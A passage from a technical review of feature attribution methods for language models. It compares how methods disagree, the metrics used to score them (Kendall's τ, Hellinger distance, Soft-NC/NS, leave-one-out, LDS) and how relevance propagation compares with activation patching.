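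The team tested a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The table gives the average Kendall's τ for some of the pairs, with 500 texts per dataset for each of three training runs. "Attention" means the raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

| Pair of methods | IMDb, BiLSTM | IMDb, DistilBERT | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, DistilBERT |
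|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Across all five datasets, the average τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs of methods that share an algorithm. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods order only about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both estimate Shapley values, hardly agree on DistilBERT.

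Two methods can highlight the same words and still have a low τ. Suppose they choose the same ten words in a 200-word review and put them in the same order, but arrange the other 190 at random. The average τ would be only 0.10, because about 90% of the word pairs that τ compares consist of two unimportant words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a follow-up by Neely and colleagues, shows an SST-2 sentence for which the heatmaps look similar and most methods highlight "technically", yet τ averages 0.01.

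Unimportant words can't fully explain the disagreement, since the IMDb reviews given to the BiLSTM also contain many of them, and LIME and integrated gradients still reach 0.65 on that model. Random sampling may account for part of it. LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each text, which is not many for a review of up to 240 tokens. Comparing two LIME runs with different random seeds would show how much agreement is possible before another method is involved.

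### Check that the methods answer the same question

If one method explains the logit of "Positive" and another explains its probability, they can disagree without either being wrong. The baseline and the unit of text can have the same effect. Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices that can differ between them:

- **Value function:** what it means for a feature to be absent.
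- **Reference:** what the method compares the input with.
- **Path:** the route from the reference to the input, if there is one.
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as close to the original.
- **Conservation rule:** what total a method preserves as it passes credit back through the network.

The value function can replace absent words with reference values, or it can average over the words that would normally appear there, given the rest of the text. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options give the same results only if the features are independent. Words in a review are not independent, since "way too" makes "short" or "long" much more likely than "superb". Shapley values can therefore differ between the two options even when both are calculated exactly.

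The baseline can change even a very simple explanation. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data in which the output is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. Take a case where X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 2, and suppose the model has learned the formula perfectly:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | Question it answers |
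|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output change with this feature? |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2 | How much does the feature add compared with zero? |
| Integrated gradients, average baseline | 1 | 0 | How much does it add compared with its average? |

Which feature is most important depends on the baseline, and all three answers are correct. Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement comes from such differences in what methods measure, rather than from differences in quality. Their evidence comes from tabular data, where an average value is a natural baseline, but text has no equally natural choice.

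The unit being scored also matters. In the image experiments of Krishna and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches of each picture, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. The two pairs use different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, but it suggests that methods may agree much better on sentences than on tokens.

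A fair comparison starts by giving both methods the same target, the same units and, as far as possible, the same baseline. For example, if integrated gradients uses a baseline of zeros and LIME deletes words, rerunning LIME with zeros would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Some researchers have used agreement as a test of attribution methods. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and concluded that "attention is not explanation". Others then presented higher correlations as evidence that their versions of attention were more faithful. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes there is one ideal ranking and that the established methods come close to it. They found that the established methods don't agree with each other either, which makes that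 assumption hard to believe.

Methods can also agree closely because they share an error. Grad-SHAP extends integrated gradients, so their high correlation in every column of the table doesn't independently confirm either method. Similarly, two methods that freeze the attention weights could give "owned" the same score and both omit its effect on attention.

It is even possible to train a model so that attribution methods agree about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty for disagreement to the usual training objective:

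$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first term measures errors on the task. The second is lower when plain gradients and integrated gradients are more correlated. This correlation is a mixture of the correlation between their values and the correlation between their ranks. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

The team tested this on three tabular datasets. For California Housing, λ = 0.5 raised the pairwise rank agreement between the two methods from 87% to 96% on held-out data. It also raised the agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, still above a linear model's 81.5%.

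Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the explanations had become uninformative by adding as many random features as real ones and counting how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. Their conclusion that the training didn't corrupt the explanations fits two of the datasets, where random features appeared no more often than before for any of the six methods. On California Housing, however, random features became more common for five of the six methods, and for SHAP the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

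The California Housing result doesn't prove that SHAP became less faithful, because the new model may have relied more on the random features. In either case, the methods agreed more while one of them gave those features more weight. The penalty also changes the model, so the higher agreement doesn't show how well the methods explain a model trained without the penalty.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

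In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a large class of methods and models, no rule for reading attribution scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to a change in one feature. Sarpong and Commey cite this theorem as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

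The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

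The problem appears even with one feature, whose baseline value is 0 and input value is 1. The first model's output equals the feature. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls at a constant rate, reaching 1 when the feature is 1 and continuing to fall after that. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But if the feature increases from 1 to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.8.

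Someone who sees only the score can't tell which model produced it. If they answer "rising" with probability c, they are right about the first model with probability c and about the second with probability 1 − c. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the person guessed by tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to models with many features, showing that models with the same attribution can behave in arbitrarily different ways near the input, and that models with different attributions can behave identically there.

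The proof has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models contains many functions made of straight segments, as it does for ordinary neural networks. The team expects a similar result for features that take more than a few discrete values.

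The theorem's guarantee is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients is useless for any particular trained model. The team also reports average-case failures, in theory for polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, but not on text. The theorem doesn't directly cover tests that replace a word with the baseline, because it assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline can therefore still do well on removal benchmarks that replace words with zeros.

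A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), proves a separate negative result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring such features as a group. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For instance, to find out whether "short" lowers the probability of "Positive", a researcher could replace "short" with several other words and record how the probability changes each time.

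### Disagreement as a warning sign

In the second one-feature model, integrated gradients gives a score of +1 and the plain gradient gives −2. Both scores are correct. In a linear model they would have the same sign here, so their opposite signs show that the slope of the output changes somewhere between the baseline and the input. Neither score alone would show this. The disagreement is therefore evidence about the model as well as about the methods.

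Krishna and colleagues found that, on both tabular datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up its weighted features. But neither they nor Neely and colleagues tested whether disagreement is higher on inputs where the attributions are less faithful. Disagreement is a plausible warning sign of unfaithful attributions, but there is little evidence yet on how reliable it is.

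Disagreement between methods matters more when a conclusion depends on the choice of method. A report that a model penalises "short" is weak if one reasonable method gives the word a negative score and another gives it a positive one. If the researcher tried both and published only the first, readers wouldn't know that the methods disagreed. Reporting results from several methods prevents this, provided they don't all share the same algorithm.

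Krishna and colleagues also studied how people deal with disagreement in practice. They report 24 data scientists in their introduction but 25 participants in the description of the study, about half of them from universities. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal risk scores, and in 68% of the answers they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When explanations disagreed, participants favoured KernelSHAP most, choosing it in 66.7% of the cases in which it appeared, compared with only 7.0% for input×gradient.

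In about a third of cases, people justified their choice by the method's theory or publication date, and in another third by how well the explanation matched their intuition. The paper also reports that 86% of those who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work (12 of only 14 people) used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them.

Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests in their 2021 paper. A year later, they suggested also having people check whether explanations match human intuition. This check makes sense if the explanation has to be useful to a reader, but not as a way to find out what the model relied on, because choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

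Agreement scores are therefore best used to decide what to test next. In the example, methods A and B both rank "superb" first with a positive sign, but they give "short" different signs. Altering "short" and rerunning the model would show which sign matches the word's effect in this review.

### Disagreement between models

Attributions from the same method can also differ between models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can explain a closed model by studying an open one. They applied leave-one-out to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main dataset was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. They scored sentences and words separately, using the change in the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers.

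They measured agreement with r², the squared correlation between two models' scores. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.451 when they removed sentences and 0.168 when they removed words, equivalent to correlations of about 0.67 and 0.41. Unlike the scores of Krishna and colleagues, r² uses the size of the effects and has no cut-off k, so these numbers can't be compared with feature agreement.

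Random variation seems to explain little of the disagreement over sentences. Repeated runs of the same comparison gave an r² of at least 0.913, while shuffling the attributions gave 0.175. The paper's main text doesn't give equivalent limits for words, so the r² of 0.168 for words is harder to interpret. Removing one word usually has a small effect, so random variation matters more. Models may also agree on which sentence contains the evidence but depend on different words within it.

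The models' answers agreed more closely than their attributions, with a median r² of 0.718 for the log-odds on the full prompts. The team initially concluded that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons. But much of that 0.718 comes from both models giving high log-odds when the answer is yes and low ones when it is no. On questions that both models correctly answered yes, their attributions agreed more closely (r² of 0.559) than their confidence, as measured by the log-odds (r² of 0.214).

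The same study has an example of agreement without accuracy. The open models' average attention weights were very similar (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention hardly predicted the effect of removing a sentence from another model's input (median r² of 0.002). Chlenski and colleagues also found that attention rollout was almost unrelated to the simpler ways of combining attention weights, even though each method was highly consistent across models.

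How well one model can stand in for another depends on the prompt. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. Its predictions were right 82% of the time on the third of prompts where Qwen's answer was most strongly supported by a single sentence, and 47% of the time on the rest. On that third, a random guess would have been right 29% of the time, but choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time.

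## Measuring distance: changes in the output and gaps from direct ablation

Papers on attribution use the word "distance" for three different comparisons, and a large value means something different in each.

| What researchers compare | What a large distance means |
|---|---|
| The model's output before and after a change to the input | The changed words mattered to the output |
| Two methods' scores for the same text | The methods disagree, or they use different scales |
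| A method's scores and the measured effects of removing words | The method reproduces the ablation poorly |

### Comparing the model's outputs

Disruption and recovery scores track a single number, the target's probability. The measures below compare all the next-token probabilities before the change (P) with those after it (Q):

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \qquad H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

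Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Hellinger distance (H) compares the square roots of the probabilities, which gives more weight to changes in unlikely tokens. Both range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities. It has no upper limit, and swapping the two distributions can change the result. For example, the divergence between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

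Suppose a model gives "Amazon" a probability of 0.8, "Apple" 0.2 and "Google" 0, and blanking out one word of the prompt changes these to 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The probability of the target, "Amazon", hasn't changed, so a disruption score would show no effect. Total variation is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has moved. Hellinger distance is √0.2, or about 0.45. KL divergence is infinite, because "Apple" has gone from a positive probability to zero.

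In theory, a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so KL divergence stays finite. But KL divergence can depend on probabilities too small to matter. If we changed the zeros in this example to 0.001 and the 0.2 to 0.199, KL divergence would be 1.05. If the zeros were one in a million instead, it would be 2.44, while Hellinger distance would rise only from 0.41 to 0.45 and total variation would stay close to 0.2.

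The distance should count the swap of "Apple" for "Google" if the goal is to measure everything the blanked word does to the prediction, but not if the goal is only to explain why the model answered "Amazon".

These measures also don't show the direction of a change. If removing "superb" from a film review lowers the probability of "Positive" from 0.80 to 0.65, and removing "weird" raises it to 0.95, total variation is 0.15 both times (assuming "Negative" is the only other answer). A benchmark based on such a distance therefore rewards a method for ranking complaints highly as well as praise, even if the method is supposed to explain why the model answered "Positive".

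### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Zhao and Aletras designed Soft-NC and Soft-NS (soft normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency) to take account of the size of the scores and avoid removing whole tokens. Both metrics set a random part of each token's embedding to zero, and the size of that part depends on the token's score, a, which must be between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each number in the embedding with probability a, and Soft-NC with probability 1 − a. For a token with a score of 0.9 and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, Soft-NS keeps about 3,686 of them and Soft-NC about 410.

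They then measure the drop in the probability of the predicted label and divide it by the drop for an input of all zeros. Soft-NC is this ratio, and Soft-NS is 1 minus the ratio, apart from their rule for negative drops. Higher scores are better for both.

The soft versions have higher diagnosticity, meaning that a real attribution scores better than a random one more often. Diagnosticity is 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness, compared with 0.394 for the hard version, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency, compared with 0.349. For comparison, a coin toss would give 0.5 if there were no ties. The soft and hard versions also rank the methods differently. Of the five methods, DeepLIFT had the highest diagnosticity under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under the hard version (0.372).

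Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted both scores to text generation. A classifier divides its probability among a few labels, but a generative model divides it among tens of thousands of tokens. They found that the probability of one specific token was so sensitive that perturbing the prompt often reduced it almost to zero. Different attributions then produced nearly the same drop. They therefore replaced the drop with the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions:

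$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Each H measures how far the prediction for an altered prompt is from the prediction for the full prompt. The altered prompt is all zeros for H₀, mostly keeps the high-scoring tokens for H_keep, and mostly loses them for H_remove. If H₀, H_keep and H_remove are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, both scores are 0.67. Soft-NC can exceed 1, because a partly erased prompt may change the prediction more than an all-zero prompt does.

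Zhao and Shan chose Hellinger distance because it is simple, symmetric and bounded between 0 and 1. However, with this change, their version measures the effect on the whole prediction, while most of the methods they test explain one target token.

Zhao and Shan's attribution method, also called ReAGent, repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the prompt's tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in missing words. If the target's probability falls, the method raises the replaced tokens' importance scores. Zhao and Shan compared it with seven other methods on three datasets and six models, and averaged the results by dataset and by model. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons.

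### Keeping the same amount of text

In a disruption or recovery test, every method removes or keeps the same number of tokens. In a soft test, the scores determine how much of the input survives. The expected share in the Soft-NS test is simply the average score:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i$$

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, object that a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more of the text, so it can do better without being more faithful. Their results for the original scores on IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrate the problem. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks out each token's representation inside the model and measures the effect.

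| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

On Soft-NS, random scores beat every established method, most likely because they keep about four times as many words as the gradient methods. This explanation fits the Soft-NC results less well. That test removes the words in the second column, so random scores remove the most text, yet they do no better than integrated gradients.

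The proposed correction, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose method A gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and method B gives them 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The ranking is the same, but A keeps two tokens on average and B keeps 1.3. At π = 0.5, α is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B's scores are replaced by their square roots, which equal A's scores, and the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random perturbations each, and take the area under the curve.

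The correction doesn't work for every set of scores. A score of 0 stays at 0 for any positive α, so a method that gives half the tokens a score of 0 can't keep more than half the text. Signed scores also have to be converted to the range 0 to 1 first. If "weird" has a score of −0.4, using its absolute value makes it important, while rescaling from the lowest score to the highest makes it one of the least important words.

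After the correction, the ranking of methods on IMDb nearly reverses. Last-layer attention and Value Zeroing, which scored lowest on the original Soft-NS, take the top two places on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and random scores come last.

ReAGent also looks much weaker. Its average π-Soft-NC across five datasets is almost the same as that of random scores, 0.761 against 0.779 on one model and 0.502 against 0.499 on the other. The correction may not be the reason, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save time, while in Zhao and Shan's tests it averaged between 108 and 364 steps, depending on the model.

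Grad-ELLM has the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, but these averages overstate the evidence for it. On one model, its lead comes entirely from its score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Without BoolQ, it would rank fourth of nine. On the other model, the methods' averages range from 0.490 to 0.520, and random scores average 0.499. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that gave Grad-ELLM the best π-Soft result for each dataset and model, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

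Results are similar on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where Grad-ELLM averages 0.420 on π-Soft-NC and last-layer attention 0.416. Random scores average 0.377, more than input×gradient, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Huang and Chan acknowledge that methods generally beat random scores only when more than half the text is involved. They say they don't know whether this is because the model needs the context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

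Their version of the test also removes text differently. Zhao and Aletras zero individual numbers within an embedding, but Huang and Chan's formula randomly keeps or blanks each token's whole embedding. Each altered text therefore has complete gaps, the kind of out-of-distribution input that soft removal was supposed to avoid. The averages still reflect the size of the scores, because a token with a score of 0.9 is kept in more of the 15 samples than one with a score of 0.2.

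### Comparing two sets of scores

Two methods can agree completely and still produce numbers that are far apart. Suppose method B attributes a logit and gets values ten times as large as those of method A, which attributes a probability, while method C reverses A's order:

| Method | Audible.com | owned | by | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

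The Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 6.10 between A and B and 0.89 between A and C. By this measure, C is almost seven times closer to A than B is, even though C contradicts A and B differs from A only in its units.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of scale by comparing only the directions of the vectors. It is 1.00 for A and B and 0.13 for A and C. Dividing each method's scores by their sum also removes the effect of scale and turns B into A exactly, but it works poorly with signed scores. If the scores for praise and complaints in a review nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the division inflates every score. If the sum is negative, the division reverses every sign.

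Two methods' scores can also differ in scale because they mean different things. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of multiplying three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any input to zero reduces the output to zero, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 24. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs, splitting it equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, those inputs get 6 each and the 4 gets 12.

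The Euclidean distance between these two sets of scores is 28.1, but it falls to 0.20 after dividing each set by its sum. Most of the raw distance arises because relevance propagation shares out a total of 24, while leave-one-out counts the same loss of 24 three times. The remaining difference is a fault of relevance propagation, whose scores depend on the order of multiplication. If the network multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores become 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same.

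You et al. found the same fault in a small trained network for recognising handwritten digits. They built two versions that compute the same function but multiply in a different order. The two versions had identical leave-one-out scores, but their scores from AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, had a correlation of only 0.79.

### Leave-one-out as a reference

A leave-one-out reference depends on how a word is removed and which output is recorded. Blanking "owned" and recording the logit of "Amazon" gives a different reference from deleting "owned" and recording the probability of "Amazon". A method's distance from one reference doesn't determine its distance from the other.

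Correlation with leave-one-out covers every word, including many with no effect. Top-k drop checks only the words that a method ranks highest, by removing all k of them together:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid x\setminus T_k)$$

A larger drop in the answer's log-probability is better. This measure is comprehensiveness at a single cut-off, with log-probabilities in place of probabilities. Logarithms are convenient for long answers because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Researchers can compute the same drop for the top k words as ranked by leave-one-out and check how close a faster method comes to it.

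The linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead tests whether the attribution scores predict the effect of many different removals. It comes from research on tracing a model's output to its training examples. Researchers choose random subsets of the input, S₁ to S_m, run the model on each one, and record its output f(S_j). The attribution's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the words in it. LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the outputs and the predictions:

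$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

LDS uses all the scores, but it evaluates them on texts that may be missing half their words. A method can therefore do well on LDS because it describes how the model handles fragments, even if it is less accurate about how the model handles the full text.

Leave-one-out misses duplicated evidence. In this invented example, the model is equally confident with "superb", "wonderful" or both, so removing only one of them doesn't change its confidence. The last two columns show predictions from two sets of attribution scores.

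| Words kept | Probability of "Positive" | Leave-one-out (0 and 0) | Equal credit (0.2 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "superb" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only "wonderful" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out gives "superb" and "wonderful" the same score as filler such as "the", so its top two words may be any two in the review. Removing "superb" and "wonderful" together gives a top-2 drop of 0.59, compared with 0 for two filler words. A method that ranked "superb" and "wonderful" first would therefore be far from the leave-one-out reference but more accurate about the model.

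The equal-credit scores are the two words' Shapley values. Their LDS across the four subsets is 0.82. No pair of scores has a higher LDS, because a sum of fixed scores can't represent that the second word makes no difference once the first is there. LDS is undefined for the leave-one-out scores, since they give the same prediction for every subset.

When all the inputs are necessary, as in the multiplication example, leave-one-out has the opposite problem and credits each input with the whole output. Removing words in pairs would detect duplicates like "superb" and "wonderful", but a 54-word review has 1,431 pairs, and this method would still miss three words with the same meaning.

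### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

You et al. compared several methods with leave-one-out on IMDb and SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They fine-tuned BERT as a sentiment classifier, hid one token at a time from its attention mechanism and recorded the change in the predicted logit. For each text, they correlated these changes with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations.

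They compared AttnLRP with an earlier method, CP-LRP. AttnLRP passes credit back through both the attention weights and the values, which carry the content of the tokens. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and passes credit back only through the values, much as DePass does in the forward direction.

The table also includes the removal gap, for which larger values are better. This is the model's output when tokens are removed from least to most relevant, minus its output when they are removed from most to least relevant, summarised over the whole sequence.

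| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out much more strongly than AttnLRP does (0.52 against 0.22). On IMDb, the two correlations are practically equal. You et al. suggest that words in IMDb's reviews, which are longer, are more closely related to each other.

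Surprisingly, leave-one-out does worse than both relevance methods in the removal test. On IMDb, its gap is less than half of theirs. We would expect this if long reviews contain several words that can replace one another, because leave-one-out would score all of them near zero and rank them too low. If so, a method that matched leave-one-out perfectly on IMDb would be worse than the relevance methods at finding the words that jointly support the label. The correlations in the table measure how well a method approximates leave-one-out, so a low value doesn't prove that the method is unfaithful.

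You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's lower correlation to how it passes credit through the softmax that produces the attention weights. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the current input. When attention is spread evenly over many tokens, that slope can poorly predict the effect of removing a token completely. They tested this explanation by switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in one layer at a time, and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers. But the switch also changes how credit is divided between the weights and the values, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from the softmax alone.

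This raises a question about LTP, because Jantsch and colleagues adapted its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP. Their own tests suggest that this treatment helps, since LTP's total on IMDb fell when they ignored the paths that control attention and gating. But those tests used Llama instead of BERT and also switched off the neurons' gates. Running CP-LRP, AttnLRP and LTP on the same model, with the same removal test, would show whether following the attention weights helps.

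### LTP against activation patching

Jantsch and colleagues compare LTP with direct intervention only for attention heads, not for input tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, each with 32 heads that move information between positions in parallel. Activation patching overwrites one head's output, usually with its output from a different prompt, and measures how much the model's answer changes. It is like leave-one-out for parts of the model, but it avoids setting outputs to zero, which the model may never have encountered. The team patched each of the 1,024 heads on 200 prompts from the indirect object task, where the model has to name the person who receives something.

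The Spearman rank correlation between LTP's scores and the patching effects was 0.39 across all heads, but 0.905 among the heads that had a real effect. In that smaller group, every head's score also had the same sign as its patching effect. According to Jantsch and colleagues, the overall correlation is low because about 900 of the 1,024 heads have almost no effect, so tiny random differences determine their order.

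A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose LTP ranked the 124 effective heads perfectly and put the other 900 in random order among themselves. For n heads, m of them in random order, the expected rank correlation is approximately:

$$\rho \approx 1 - \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^3 = 1 - \left(\frac{900}{1024}\right)^3 \approx 0.32$$

The reported 0.39 is slightly higher, so noise among the ineffective heads is enough to explain the low overall correlation. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was higher, at 0.80, because it uses the size of the effects, so the 900 heads with effects near zero contribute little to it.

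The 0.905 is based only on heads for which patching found an effect, so it leaves out any head that LTP scored highly by mistake. Such mistakes would lower the overlap between the two top-20 lists, which was 70%. Six of LTP's top 20 heads were not in patching's top 20, though some of them may have ranked just below it.

Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that duplicate each other, just as leave-one-out misses "superb" and "wonderful". This happens on the indirect object task, where Wang and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally supply the name. If Llama has similar heads, patching would underestimate both the main heads and their backups, and an LTP score that gave them more credit would count as an error.

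## Scoring against marked answers and planted evidence

Leave-one-out and activation patching compare an attribution with the results of further model runs. Comparing it with words that someone has already marked as important takes less computation. SQuAD provides such words because it includes the location of each answer in the passage.

### Answer spans in SQuAD

Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which a method's highest-scoring token lies inside the answer span. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

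Suppose the passage says "The tower opened on 31 March 1889" and the marked answer is "31 March 1889". If a method's top three words are "1889", "opened" and "March", in that order, it passes the top-1 test because "1889" is in the marked answer. Its IoU is 2/4, because the top three words and the marked answer share two of their four distinct words. A method that ranks "opened", "31" and "March" highest, in that order, has the same IoU but fails the top-1 test because "opened" is not in the marked answer.

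Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) computed both scores in *AttnLRP*, using questions that Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL answered correctly. They also ran a removal test on film reviews with Llama-2 7B, measuring the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first. Higher is better in every column. GradCAM weights the last layer's attention by its gradient, and AtMan suppresses the attention paid to each token and records the effect.

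| Method | Mixtral, top-1 (IoU) | Flan-T5-XL, top-1 (IoU) | IMDb, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) | −0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) | 1.23 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) | 1.72 |
| GradCAM | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) | −0.82 |
| AtMan | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) | −0.20 |
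| AttnLRP | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) | 2.50 |

AttnLRP has the best top-1 accuracy on Mixtral, but AtMan has a better IoU there. IoU uses all the positive scores, so a method can rank the answer first and still get a lower IoU if it gives small positive scores across the passage.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports similar top-1 results for DynamicLRP, a version of relevance propagation that works on individual mathematical operations and so needs no rules written for each architecture. The top token was in the marked answer for 93.70% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large, and in the model's own answer for 97.47% and 98.64%. The model's own answer is the better reference because a faithful attribution should point to whatever led the model to its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

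Their IoU can't be compared with AttnLRP's because theirs uses only the two highest-scoring tokens and the span the model predicted. Their SQuAD results also include no random baseline or competing method. This omission matters because RoBERTa answers by choosing a start and an end position in the passage, so the output being explained is a score for the answer's own position. Much of what the model computes at a position comes from the token there, so most reasonable methods would probably give that token a high score.

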